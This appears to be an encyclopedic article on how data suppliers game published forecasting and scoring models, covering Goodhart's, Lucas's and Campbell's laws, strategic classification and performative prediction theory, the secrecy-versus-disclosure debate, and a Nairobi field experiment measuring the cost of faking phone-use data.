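# Gaming of Published Forecasting Models by the People and Institutions That Supply Their Data

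## How a published forecast can be gamed by those it depends on

A forecasting model uses data about the past and present to estimate something nobody can yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, what a patient's care will cost next year, or how many people will be out of work in the spring. Governments, banks and insurers act on these estimates. Much of the data comes from people and institutions with a stake in the estimate, and if they know how the model works, they can adjust what they supply to get the estimate they want. This is usually called gaming. It is an old problem in economics and public administration, and a newer one in machine learning.

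A lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, based on her income, job history and past debts, and approves everyone above a cut-off. The applicant is a data supplier, meaning a person, firm or government whose records, behaviour, text or instruments a model uses. She wants to be approved whether or not she will repay. If the lender publishes its model, she can work out what to change to get above the cut-off.

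The applicant can game the model because the lender cannot directly measure what it wants to know, which is her ability to repay. *The Algorithm Game*, by the law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), calls this the key characteristic. Everything the model uses is a proxy for it, a measurable stand-in. Even a breath test for drunk drivers measures alcohol, which is close to impairment but not the same thing. A loan officer would also judge by proxies, perhaps using rules of thumb that he could not put into words. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, the only real alternative is to stop distinguishing between applicants and use a lottery or a queue.

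A supplier can shape the inputs in four ways. The first and most direct is false reporting, as when an applicant overstates her income. The second is a cosmetic change in behaviour, which is real but has no bearing on what the model predicts. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Children from homes with many books do better at school, but a school that selected pupils on that basis could expect parents to buy books nobody reads. The third is selective supply of true data, as when a firm that must show a bank some of its customer accounts picks the customers who pay on time. The fourth is tampering with the instrument or source, for example by warming a thermometer that feeds a weather forecast.

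An auditor with a payslip can expose a false income. Checking facts one by one won't expose the books in the attic or the accounts the firm handed over, because the books exist and the accounts are genuine. Hardt and colleagues restrict gaming to methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. That seems too narrow for forecasting, because a false income and a decorative bookshelf do the same damage to the estimate. Bambauer and Zarsky instead divide gaming into avoidance, alteration and obfuscation, a division that also covers people who try to confuse an algorithm as a protest.

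### Gaming, improvement and attack

Many responses to a published model are harmless or beneficial. If a loan applicant pays off an old debt because debt lowers her score, both her score and her ability to repay rise. This is improvement, because the outcome changes along with the input. In gaming, the supplier changes the inputs to shift the model's output without changing the outcome being forecast.

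It can be hard to decide what counts as gaming. In an experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, outside contractors were paid according to how far pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to particular items on the final test. The contractors replied to critics that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reports that most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous but were still arguing over whether contractors could coach pupils on similar items from other tests.

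Writers also disagree about whose purposes determine what counts as gaming. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe gaming as an attempt to secure a better outcome than the system's design intended. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reserve the word for socially undesirable behaviour that wins people something they do not merit. The definitions diverge when the model is wrong. Suppose a reliable tenant has a poor credit score because the model ignores rent, and she opens a store card purely to raise it. Her score becomes more accurate, although her chance of repaying has not changed. Cofone and Strandburg count this kind of correction as a benefit of disclosure, and a lender that ignored her store card as manipulation would make its own forecast worse.

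They also set out four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases the threat of gaming. The proxy must be loose enough to leave room for gaming, people must be able to change the disclosed features, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must raise the score without raising true eligibility. The threat depends heavily on this effort or expense, called the manipulation cost, which is low for a feature like book ownership, while age cannot be changed at all. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) had earlier concluded in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. That conclusion is most convincing for individuals who face one decision each. An institution that supplies thousands of records can spread the effort of learning the rule across all of them, so it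 can probably game algorithms in a wider range of situations.

An attack by an outsider is different from gaming by a data supplier. Someone who breaks into the lender's database and edits the records does not normally supply its data, so the lender can respond by blocking their access. It cannot exclude all its applicants, because it needs their data to make a forecast. The distinction is less clear for forecasters that read the news. When a language model searches the web to estimate the chance of a ceasefire, anyone who publishes an article becomes a data supplier.

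Models can also fail without anyone gaming them. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from search queries, badly overestimated them in the winter of 2012–13. Changes that Google had made to its search engine are a more likely cause than manipulation by users.

### How much of the model people can see

A model is published if its inputs and weights are public, or at least enough of its logic for people to predict how it will respond. A data supplier who knows only the inputs knows which ones to change but not by how much. If she also knows the weights, she can calculate the change she needs. For example, if a score adds 4 points for each year at the same address and 10 points for a landline, an applicant who is 8 points short can stay two more years or get a landline. Released code also shows details that a formula leaves out, such as how the program treats a blank answer, and lets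 her test made-up applications until one passes.

People can also infer an unpublished model's logic from its decisions, though researchers disagree about how easily. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its results. Cofone and Strandburg, writing about commercial rivals, think reverse engineering is extremely difficult if not impossible, because the results are spread across many people and often only the decision-maker can evaluate them all. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because much depends on whether the people concerned share what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg cite the case of Uber drivers, who organised through online communities to game the company's algorithm, while Uber kept changing the system to close the loopholes it found.

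One reason to publish a forecasting model despite the risk of gaming is to hold whoever runs it accountable. Cofone and Strandburg treat that operator as an agent of the public with private interests, and they argue that operators can use warnings about gaming to hide bias or shoddy work. New York City does not tell parents how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules and random numbers, and officials defend this partly on the ground that parents would game the system. The officials may be right, but disclosure would also expose them to criticism. Publication also lets people see when a model relies on a wrong or unsuitable figure and complain about it. In some settings, the law entitles people to an explanation. Publication can also help people plan. A student who knows what counts can pursue the right education, and a borrower can form better financial habits.

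But gaming wastes suppliers' effort and makes the model less accurate. Bambauer and Zarsky also worry that its effects are unequal, because some groups are less willing or able to game than others. A regulator can choose something between full disclosure and complete secrecy. The designers can disclose their choice of training data and the model's objective, which Cofone and Strandburg think suppliers cannot game because the designers control them. They can show the more sensitive details only to an auditor.

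### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Discussions of gaming lean heavily on three claims from the 1970s, and often run them together.

The economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England when it was studying whether the demand for money was predictable. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank's 1970 estimates showed a stable relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, which it did in 1971. Over the next two years its preferred measure, broad money, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart blames much of this on banks that were newly free to compete. They offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The narrower measure of money, on which the Bank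 had placed less weight, remained predictable. He saw much the same pattern abroad, where the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote to a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law, which is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, credits the better-known restatement, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. He says his own version rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target may overlook manipulation because they too would like to report a success, a point missing from the restatement.

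Robert Lucas supplied an argument where Goodhart had an observation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, starts from the standard economic model of the time:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside forces, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. Economists compared two policies by holding θ fixed and changing x. But θ summarises how people decide what to spend, invest and charge, which depends on the policies they expect, so θ changes when the policy rule changes.

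People cut back very little in response to a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, because they base their spending largely on the income they expect over the long run. A model fitted to ordinary changes in income will therefore forecast too large a fall in spending, even though the spending figures are accurate and nobody has misled anyone.

Lucas thought his critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. He also used it to argue for openness, at least about policy. People's responses may be predictable when everyone understands the policy rule, but not when decisions are arbitrary and unannounced, so policy makers who want to forecast what citizens will do must explain their policies to them. This argument is in tension with the common use of Goodhart's law to justify secrecy.

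Campbell wrote about social indicators such as crime figures and test scores. In a paper first presented in 1974, he argued that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His distinctive addition is the damage to the process. When test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop showing what pupils know, and the teaching also gets worse. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One example came from Chicago, where people distrusted the heavily guarded vote counts but trusted the barely guarded census. He thought this was because no political decision had depended on the census until recently.

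Campbell's law comes closest to gaming as defined above. Goodhart's regularity can collapse because banks respond to a new freedom, and Lucas's parameters shift because consumers respond sensibly to a tax, but neither group is reacting to a forecast. None of the three claims quantifies how much accuracy a particular model loses. That depends on what its data suppliers stand to gain from gaming it and what they would have to give up to do so, and calculating it requires a formal model of the game between them and the forecaster.

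### Simple formulas and AI models

Most documented cases of gaming involve simple published formulas, with fairly few inputs and with weights that anyone can look up. How far these cases apply to modern AI is partly guesswork, because some of the features that distinguish AI models make gaming easier and others make it harder.

Using many inputs should make a forecast harder to game, but a long list is also likely to include some that take little effort to change, and a supplier who has the code can use a computer to find them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that in a complex model it is unclear which combination of changes would help, and that making all of them at once takes a lot of effort. Bambauer and Zarsky list extra data and extra complexity among the ways designers can counter gaming, along with changing the model rapidly and using inputs that people cannot easily alter.

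Text seems to be the input most vulnerable to gaming, because rewording a statement takes almost no effort and a writer can test drafts on a freely downloadable language model before publishing. Using many sources may offer some protection, since a forecaster that reads ten accounts of an event can discount one that differs from the rest, provided the accounts come from different writers.

Retraining a model, or refitting it on newer data, limits how long any one trick works, but the newer data include people's responses to the old model. Once enough parents have filled their attics with books, the number of books in a home predicts less. The refitted model then gives it less weight, and children whose families do read their books lose an advantage they had honestly. A supplier who expects the retraining can also plant data now for the next model to learn from. The economic forecasters Lucas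 described were already refitting their equations constantly. This worked well for forecasting the next few quarters, but in his view it gave them no guide to the effects of a policy change.

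## The theory of scoring people who know the rule

Retraining corrects a model after people have gamed it. A designer who knows what people want, and how hard each change is for them to make, can also predict their response and choose a rule that will still work after they respond. Such a rule is called strategy-robust. Theorists have studied how much accuracy it preserves and whether the designer benefits from keeping it secret.

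### Setting the bar higher in advance

Hardt and colleagues describe a two-move game they call strategic classification. The designer first commits to a published rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person then decides whether to change her features, the facts about her that the rule uses. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so she changes her features when doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The designer then applies the rule to the resulting features and succeeds if the decision matches the correct label for the person's original features.

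Suppose the school that selects pupils by the number of books at home wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and any family will buy extra books to get a place as long as it needs fewer than 40. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with more than 60 books can clear it. If it sets the bar at 140, families that started with more than 100 buy any books they still need, and the rest find it too expensive. The school then selects exactly the children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule. But families pay for this, since one with 110 books has to buy 30 useless ones to get a place it deserved anyway.

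Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, which means that they have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Here x is where a person starts and x′ is where she ends up. The cost is a value assigned to the end point minus a value assigned to the starting point, and is never less than zero. Book buying fits this form. With such costs, people can switch at no cost between any two sets of features that have the same value, so a rule that accepted one set and rejected the other would achieve nothing. The designer therefore loses nothing by accepting everyone whose features have a value above some threshold, and only has to choose that threshold. The algorithm takes a sample of people with known labels, works out who would end up above each candidate threshold, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors.

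This works even when the true labels follow a pattern too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, because people's changes blur the fine detail that made the pattern hard to learn. But "nearly optimal" only means close to the best that any published rule could achieve against these responses, and even the best rule may perform poorly. If people can change the one informative feature without effort or expense, no published rule can do better than one that ignores it.

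For general costs the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists expect to have none. It is hard because accepting any set of features also admits everyone who can easily change theirs to match, wanted or not, and these groups can overlap in complicated ways. The result holds even if costs behave like ordinary distances and the designer knows everyone's true label. But it concerns worst cases and very close approximations, so it does not show that a lender with a dozen ordinary inputs would be unable to find a good rule.

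Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for reviewing places. They guessed how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features, such as by removing a web link, and then simulated spammers for whom the difficulty differed from the guesses. The researchers' rule beat a standard classifier once the spammers gamed even a little. However, no real spammers responded to the rule, and the guesses were still roughly right in the simulations.

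### A worked example

Many forecasts are numbers rather than decisions to accept or reject someone, and a small example shows how gaming makes such forecasts less accurate. Each person has a natural trait x, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, and the outcome y equals x. The designer forecasts y as a + b × (observed x). Everyone wants a high forecast, so each person raises her observed x by b × g, where g is her gaming ability. The increase grows with b because each extra unit of observed x adds b to her forecast. Half the people have a g of 0 and the other half have a g of 2, regardless of their x.

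The forecast is then a + b(x + bg), which misses y by (1 − b)x − b²g − a. Squaring this and averaging over the population gives

error = (1 − b)² + b⁴ × variance of g + (a + b² × mean of g)²

In this population, g has mean 1 and variance 1. The (1 − b)² term is the loss from giving x too little weight. The b⁴ term comes from differences in gaming ability, and the last term comes from the average amount of gaming.

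A designer who fits the rule to data from before anyone responded will choose b = 1 and a = 0, which has no error on those data. Once people respond, the error is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Half the forecasts are exactly right, and the other half are too high by 2. If the designer then refits only the constant, a becomes −1 and the last term becomes zero, which reduces the error to 1. Forecasting 0 for everyone would give the same error, because the variance of y is 1.

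Refitting the slope as well reduces the error further. When people respond to a slope b, the observed x has variance 1 + b² and covariance 1 with y, so ordinary regression gives a new slope of 1/(1 + b²). People respond to the new slope, the designer refits again, and the slope moves from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, in shrinking swings. It settles at b ≈ 0.682, where b = 1/(1 + b²). The constant settles at −b², and the error is 0.318² + 0.682⁴ ≈ 0.318.

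A designer who anticipates the response can reduce the error further. With the constant set to −b², the error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. This is smallest when 2b³ + b = 1, which gives b ≈ 0.590 and an error of 0.168 + 0.121 = 0.289.

Gaming does lasting damage to the forecast only because g differs between people. If g were 1 for everyone, the designer could forecast perfectly by setting b = 1 and a = −1, which subtracts the same shift from every observation. When g varies and the slope is 1, someone with x = 0 and g = 2 looks exactly like someone with x = 2 and g = 0, and no choice of constant can separate them. Variation in gaming therefore matters more to a forecaster than the average amount of it.

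### Where retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study every kind of forecast that changes what it forecasts, including cases without any gaming. A bank that charges a borrower more because it thinks she may default, for example, makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that arise when the designer uses a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how wrong a forecast is. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

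PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest such risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. In the worked example, the stable slope is 0.68 and the optimal slope is 0.59. They differ because a designer who retrains treats people's current behaviour as fixed, whereas one who chooses the optimal slope accounts for how behaviour changes with the slope.

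Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how fast the slope of the loss can change. The condition requires that people not react too strongly to the model. Retraining can fail as soon as ε reaches γ/β. If outcomes are 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 for ever.

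In the worked example, retraining settles only if the variance of g is below 4, and it cycles if the variance is above 4. Suppose g is 0 for half the people and 6 for the rest, which gives a variance of 9. The slope then ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. Each time the designer retrains on data from people who had little reason to game, the designer gives x a large weight again, and people game heavily in the next round. The error alternates between 9.0 and 0.85, while a designer who anticipated the response would choose a slope of one third and have a steady error of 0.56.

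Retraining in smaller steps can stop such a cycle. If the designer moves only halfway to the refitted slope each time, the slope settles near 0.40, with an error of 0.60. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that limit the size of each update for this reason, and reports that researchers have extended the convergence results to neural networks. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

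A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that all stable and optimal points lie within a distance 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. So if people respond weakly, a designer who retrains ends up near the best model. If they respond more strongly, the bound may be too loose to guarantee this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and retraining still converges, but to the point with the highest performative risk.

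Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender that repeatedly retrained its model. Applicants could change three of the ten features, such as how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large, and only the runs with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. All the simulated applicants moved their features by the same amount, so the simulation tests whether retraining settles but leaves out the differences between people that caused the lasting damage in the worked example.

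### Giving less weight to what people can change

The worked example is a case of a model by Frankel and Kartik. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) proves that the optimal slope is always below any positive slope at which retraining could settle. The designer should therefore give the data less weight than a regression on those same data would.

Their argument starts from the stable slope of 0.68, where the designer is making the best possible use of the data. Lowering the slope slightly from there adds almost no error, but even a small reduction gives people less reason to game and so makes the data more informative. In the example, lowering the slope to 0.59 cuts the error that comes from uninformative data from 0.318 to 0.258. Not using the better data to the full adds 0.031, so total error still falls, from 0.318 to 0.289.

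A designer who commits to a lower slope will find it hard to keep. When people are responding to a slope of 0.59, a regression on their data gives 0.74, and an analyst who sees that will want to raise the slope. If the designer raises it, people respond to the higher slope and the gain disappears. Routine retraining raises the slope automatically. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition has a similar effect, because a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage against rivals that use them fully. They think a competitive market will produce the stable slope and that a government might improve on it by intervening. A single agency that everyone must deal with is better placed to keep the slope low.

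They expect the same reasoning to apply to models with many inputs, where the designer should reduce the weight most on the inputs that are easiest to manipulate. If the length of someone's credit history is harder to change than how much of her credit limit she is using this month, a credit score should give more weight to the first and less to the second. When gaming ability is unrelated to the trait, the right slope also falls steadily as people's gaming abilities vary more.

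The advice can be wrong if gaming ability is itself worth knowing. A college may care whether an applicant is good at preparing for tests, because that skill will help her later. With the example's numbers, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to estimate. It can also reverse if the designer values the effort itself, as a school does when pupils learn by studying for an exam. The proof is also limited to straight-line rules. Still, this is probably the theory's most useful result for a forecaster who predicts a single outcome from inputs that people change without affecting that outcome, because it improves accuracy without hiding anything.

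### The case for secrecy

All these results assume that people know the rule. When it is secret, people can still guess at it from the decisions their friends and neighbours receive. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people act on such guesses.

They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the designer's rule, f̂ is people's estimate of it, and err(f, f̂) is the designer's error rate when people respond to f̂. If the price is positive, the designer would have been more accurate with the rule in the open. The designer they have in mind uses a strategy-robust rule and keeps it secret as an extra precaution.

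The school with its bar at 140 books shows why this can go wrong. A family with 110 books would buy 30 more to reach the bar. If it believes the bar is at 135, it buys only 25, and the school turns away a child it wanted. The bar works only if qualified families know where it is. People who change their features tend to aim exactly for the bar, so a small mistake about its position can change the result for many of them. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes in this way exceeds twice the designer's error rate under disclosure. Below that level, it may be positive or negative, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel the designer's mistakes.

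In the paper's artificial test population, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error rate when each person had only a few past decisions to learn from. The increase levelled off near 30 points after about 100 decisions, even though people's estimates of the rule were by then very close. The set-up is harsh because qualified people have a trait above 0 and the robust bar is at about 2, so nearly half the population is qualified but has to move to get in.

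Another test used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website on which people lend to one another. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the lender refused about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under an open rule. One simulated applicant would have been approved if she had left her features alone, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her features and was refused as a result. Secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few connections.

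These figures are good evidence against combining a strategy-robust rule with secrecy, but weaker evidence against secrecy itself. The responses were simulated, the "true" labels were Prosper's own risk scores instead of repayments, and applicants in the main experiments aimed exactly at their best guess, although a cautious person would aim a little higher. Also, a designer confident that nobody could learn the rule would not raise the threshold.

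Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a designer who is still learning a rule and revises it as people arrive one at a time. People cannot see the current rule but know the old ones, as students do when universities publish last year's cut-offs. People respond to a weighted average of past rules in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, with γ between 0 and 1.

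The results bound the number of mistakes the designer makes in the worst case. With an open rule, the number is proportional to k_out × d, where k_out is the largest number of different profiles that any one person can present and d measures how complex the set of candidate rules is. With a hidden rule, it can be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or by a factor of k_in, the largest number of different people who can make themselves look the same. The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because people remember the old rules and keep responding to them for a while after the designer has found the right one. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies the mistakes roughly tenfold. The factor k_in arises because people who misjudge the rule may change their features without benefiting, and the designer can no longer tell who they originally were.

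Shao and colleagues also prove an upper limit for hidden rules, of the order of

min{d × k_in × k_out × ln(k_in × k_out)/(1 − γ), number of candidate rules}

so a designer choosing among only a few rules loses little by hiding them. Both the upper and the lower bounds assume that some candidate rule would make no mistakes at all if everyone knew it and responded to it, which rules out the kind of permanent loss in the worked example. The bounds also describe the unluckiest possible sequence of people. And since everyone eventually learns the old rules, the paper is really about delayed publication. It gives a designer good reason not to change rules without telling anyone, but it does not cover a rule that never comes out. The economists Leitner and Williams have modelled the corresponding choice for bank regulators.

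### When disclosure improves the inputs

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that, unlike the designers in the models so far, can benefit from the changes people make. The firm wants to hire talented applicants at a fixed wage but cannot observe talent directly, so it uses two features. One is education, which makes anyone more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other, such as wearing glasses, merely happens to be more common among talented people and is very easy to fake.

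If the firm keeps its rule secret, applicants do not know that it considers glasses, and the glasses remain informative. Talented applicants benefit without doing anything, so they have less reason to get an education. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses and the feature becomes worthless, so talented applicants can stand out only through education. When education is much cheaper for them than for the others, only they get it, and the firm can identify them perfectly. When it is only slightly cheaper, both groups get it. The firm then cannot tell them apart, but it may still gain if education raises productivity enough.

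A firm may therefore gain more from disclosure when the fakeable feature is highly predictive, because talented applicants then rely on it most. In most cases where the firm prefers disclosure, applicants would prefer secrecy, because disclosure forces them to pay for more education. Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that firms should stop regarding manipulation as bad. Their result requires an input that improves the outcome or is easier for the right people to change, and a forecaster whose inputs all lack both properties would lose accuracy.

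The firm in that model already knows which feature matters. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, argue that a designer can learn which features matter by watching how people respond. In their example, a university has noticed that school grades and the make of car in which an applicant's parents arrive on the visit day both predict success among its students. Because the two go together in the old data, no analysis of those data alone can show which one matters. If the university publishes a formula that rewards expensive cars, families will rent them, and the next regression will give cars less weight, as with the unread books. If the formula rewards grades, applicants study more and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

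In the formal version, each person spends a fixed budget on whichever feature raises her score most. The designer periodically refits an ordinary regression to all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the weights converge to the features' true effects, and that the estimate for a feature improves as more people invest in it. The proof needs a particular rule for choosing between regressions that fit equally well, so that people eventually invest in every feature.

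This is an argument for openness, because under a secret rule nobody would run these experiments for the designer. But it holds only if people change their features rather than fake them. An applicant who forges her grades learns nothing, so her results would make grades look irrelevant when they are not. The designer must also see the outcome for everyone it scores, whereas a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Finally, the model assumes that the outcome depends only on features the designer records. In the worked example, it depends on a natural trait that the designer can't separate from gaming, so retraining settles on a compromise and never recovers the true weight of 1.

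### Known costs, best responses and no collusion

Calculating a strategy-robust rule requires knowing what each change costs people. Hardt and colleagues assume that the designer knows this, and the worked example requires knowing how g varies. Mistakes about g can eliminate the rule's advantage over plain retraining. Suppose the designer believes that g is 0 or 2 and chooses a slope of 0.59, but g is really 0 or 3. Even after the designer corrects the constant, the error is 0.44. Plain retraining, which requires no knowledge of costs, would settle at an error of 0.43, and the best possible slope would give 0.39. A designer can estimate the costs from data, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya, but only by observing people who have a reason to respond.

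Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar models lead to similar data, instead of specifying costs explicitly. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) regards this assumption as the main difference between their approach and the rest of the field. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which is doubtful for a newly published score, since people may need months to discover which tricks work.

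Most of the models also assume that people respond optimally. With the school's bar at 140, a family that owns 110 books loses its place if it has never heard of the rule or thinks that buying books for show is dishonest. A rule designed for skilful gamers penalises qualified people who do not game, the same failure that Ghalme and colleagues found when the rule was secret. The linear rule penalises them less, because someone who does not respond has g = 0. Shao and colleagues note that if people learn from experience and sometimes pick a suboptimal change, a designer can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

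Finally, these models assume that people act separately. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that one applicant among many cannot influence the firm's rule by changing her own behaviour. But a large organisation or a coordinated group can influence it. If everyone in the worked example agreed to leave x alone for one round, the next regression would give a slope of 1, and they could then game a rule that made no allowance for gaming. None of the guarantees for retraining covers this, because they all treat the data as a response to current or past rules, not as an attempt to shape the next one.

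## A field experiment in Kenya: a phone-based score disclosed to its users

In all the tests described so far, researchers assumed what gaming would cost people and simulated their responses. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured these costs and then observed how people responded, in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They believe this is the first field test of a strategy-robust rule. The paper's first version dates from November 2018, before the experiment began, and its latest from October 2025. The American Economic Association hosts an online appendix dated August 2026.

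The experiment imitates digital credit, in which an app lends small sums to people based on how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. They also cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a con man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

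### The app and its weekly challenges

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so they made payments that depended on a prediction about each person. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the apps they opened and the battery level. They were paid 100 Kenyan shillings (about US$1) a week for uploading these data, plus whatever they earned from a weekly challenge.

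For the first 19 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to control weeks, with a fixed payment and no task, or to simple challenges that paid for a single behaviour. One offered 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Over the next eight weeks, ending in January 2020, people received complex challenges. One offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". The eight characteristics used in these challenges also included intelligence, marital status, technical skill and several measures of phone use. The payment formula started with a constant and added or subtracted a fixed amount for each text, call or other behaviour it included.

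In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly varied whether the formula came from a standard method or a strategy-robust one, and whether participants could see it. Those in the secret group learned only the characteristic and the maximum reward. The others also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to calculate what they would earn. As Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, participants had to accept each week's challenge before they saw it, so nobody could sign up only for the formulas they liked. Nobody received a secret challenge about a characteristic after seeing a formula for it.

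The researchers had recorded each person's characteristics beforehand, and a week of extra phone calls would not change those characteristics, so any response to the formula was gaming rather than improvement.

### What was cheap to fake

The simple challenges allowed the researchers to estimate manipulation costs. They assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs a person

cost = (c/2γ) × Δ²

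where c depends on the behaviour and γ is the person's gaming ability. Someone who earns b for each extra action will then increase the behaviour by γb/c, a straight-line response like the one in the worked example above. Since the researchers set b at random, they could estimate c from how much more people did when they were offered more. Responses were in fact roughly proportional to the payment, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

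With c measured in cents, the estimate was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent per action would thus lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that outgoing communication costs less to fake than incoming. The difference is clear for calls, since receiving one cost 1.11, more than twice as much as making one. For texts it is very small, 0.035 to send and 0.037 to receive, presumably because friends reply or will send a text if asked. When the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent about four more texts for each cent offered, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring them.

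Complex measures were harder to fake than simple counts. The estimated cost of faking was 28 for variation in the number of texts sent across weekdays, although a unit of variation is not directly comparable with a single text. How easily a behaviour could be faked had little to do with how well it predicted personal characteristics. Average battery level, for example, was among the best single predictors of income and intelligence, and people could raise it easily.

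The individual estimates are rough. In a simple regression, each extra cent paid per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1, though the responses to all the rewards together were clearly not due to chance. The estimation method also pushes c towards infinity when there is no detectable response. The estimate of c for people spending more of their time within half a kilometre of the research office was 184 billion, which means only that the researchers detected no response.

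Gaming ability varied a good deal between people. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found behaviours about 9% easier to change than others did, but most of the variation was not explained by visible traits like this. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people in how easy they were to change. They make bad inputs both because they are easy to game and because differences in gaming ability are what permanently damage a forecast.

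### Why LASSO does not do the same job

The standard rules came from LASSO, a common form of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses a constant a and weights b₁, b₂ and so on to minimise

average of (y − a − Σ bₖxₖ)² + λ Σ |bₖ|

where y is the payment a person should receive given her true characteristic, xₖ is how much she does of behaviour k, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty shrinks all the weights and reduces some to zero, which stops the regression from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. The strategy-robust method replaces xₖ with what the person would do once she knew the formula:

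average of (y − a − Σ bₖ(xₖ + γbₖ/cₖ))² + λ Σ |bₖ|

The designer does not know anyone's γ when setting the rule, so the researchers averaged over random draws from its estimated distribution. They used the same λ in both methods and allowed at most three behaviours in each formula, partly so it would fit on a small screen.

LASSO and the strategy-robust method both shrink weights, but LASSO applies the same penalty to a unit of weight on texts as to a unit on calls. In one of the researchers' simulations, the behaviour that predicted the outcome better was also eight times easier to change. As λ increased, LASSO dropped the other behaviour first and kept the one that people would game. The strategy-robust method shifted weight towards the behaviour that was harder to change.

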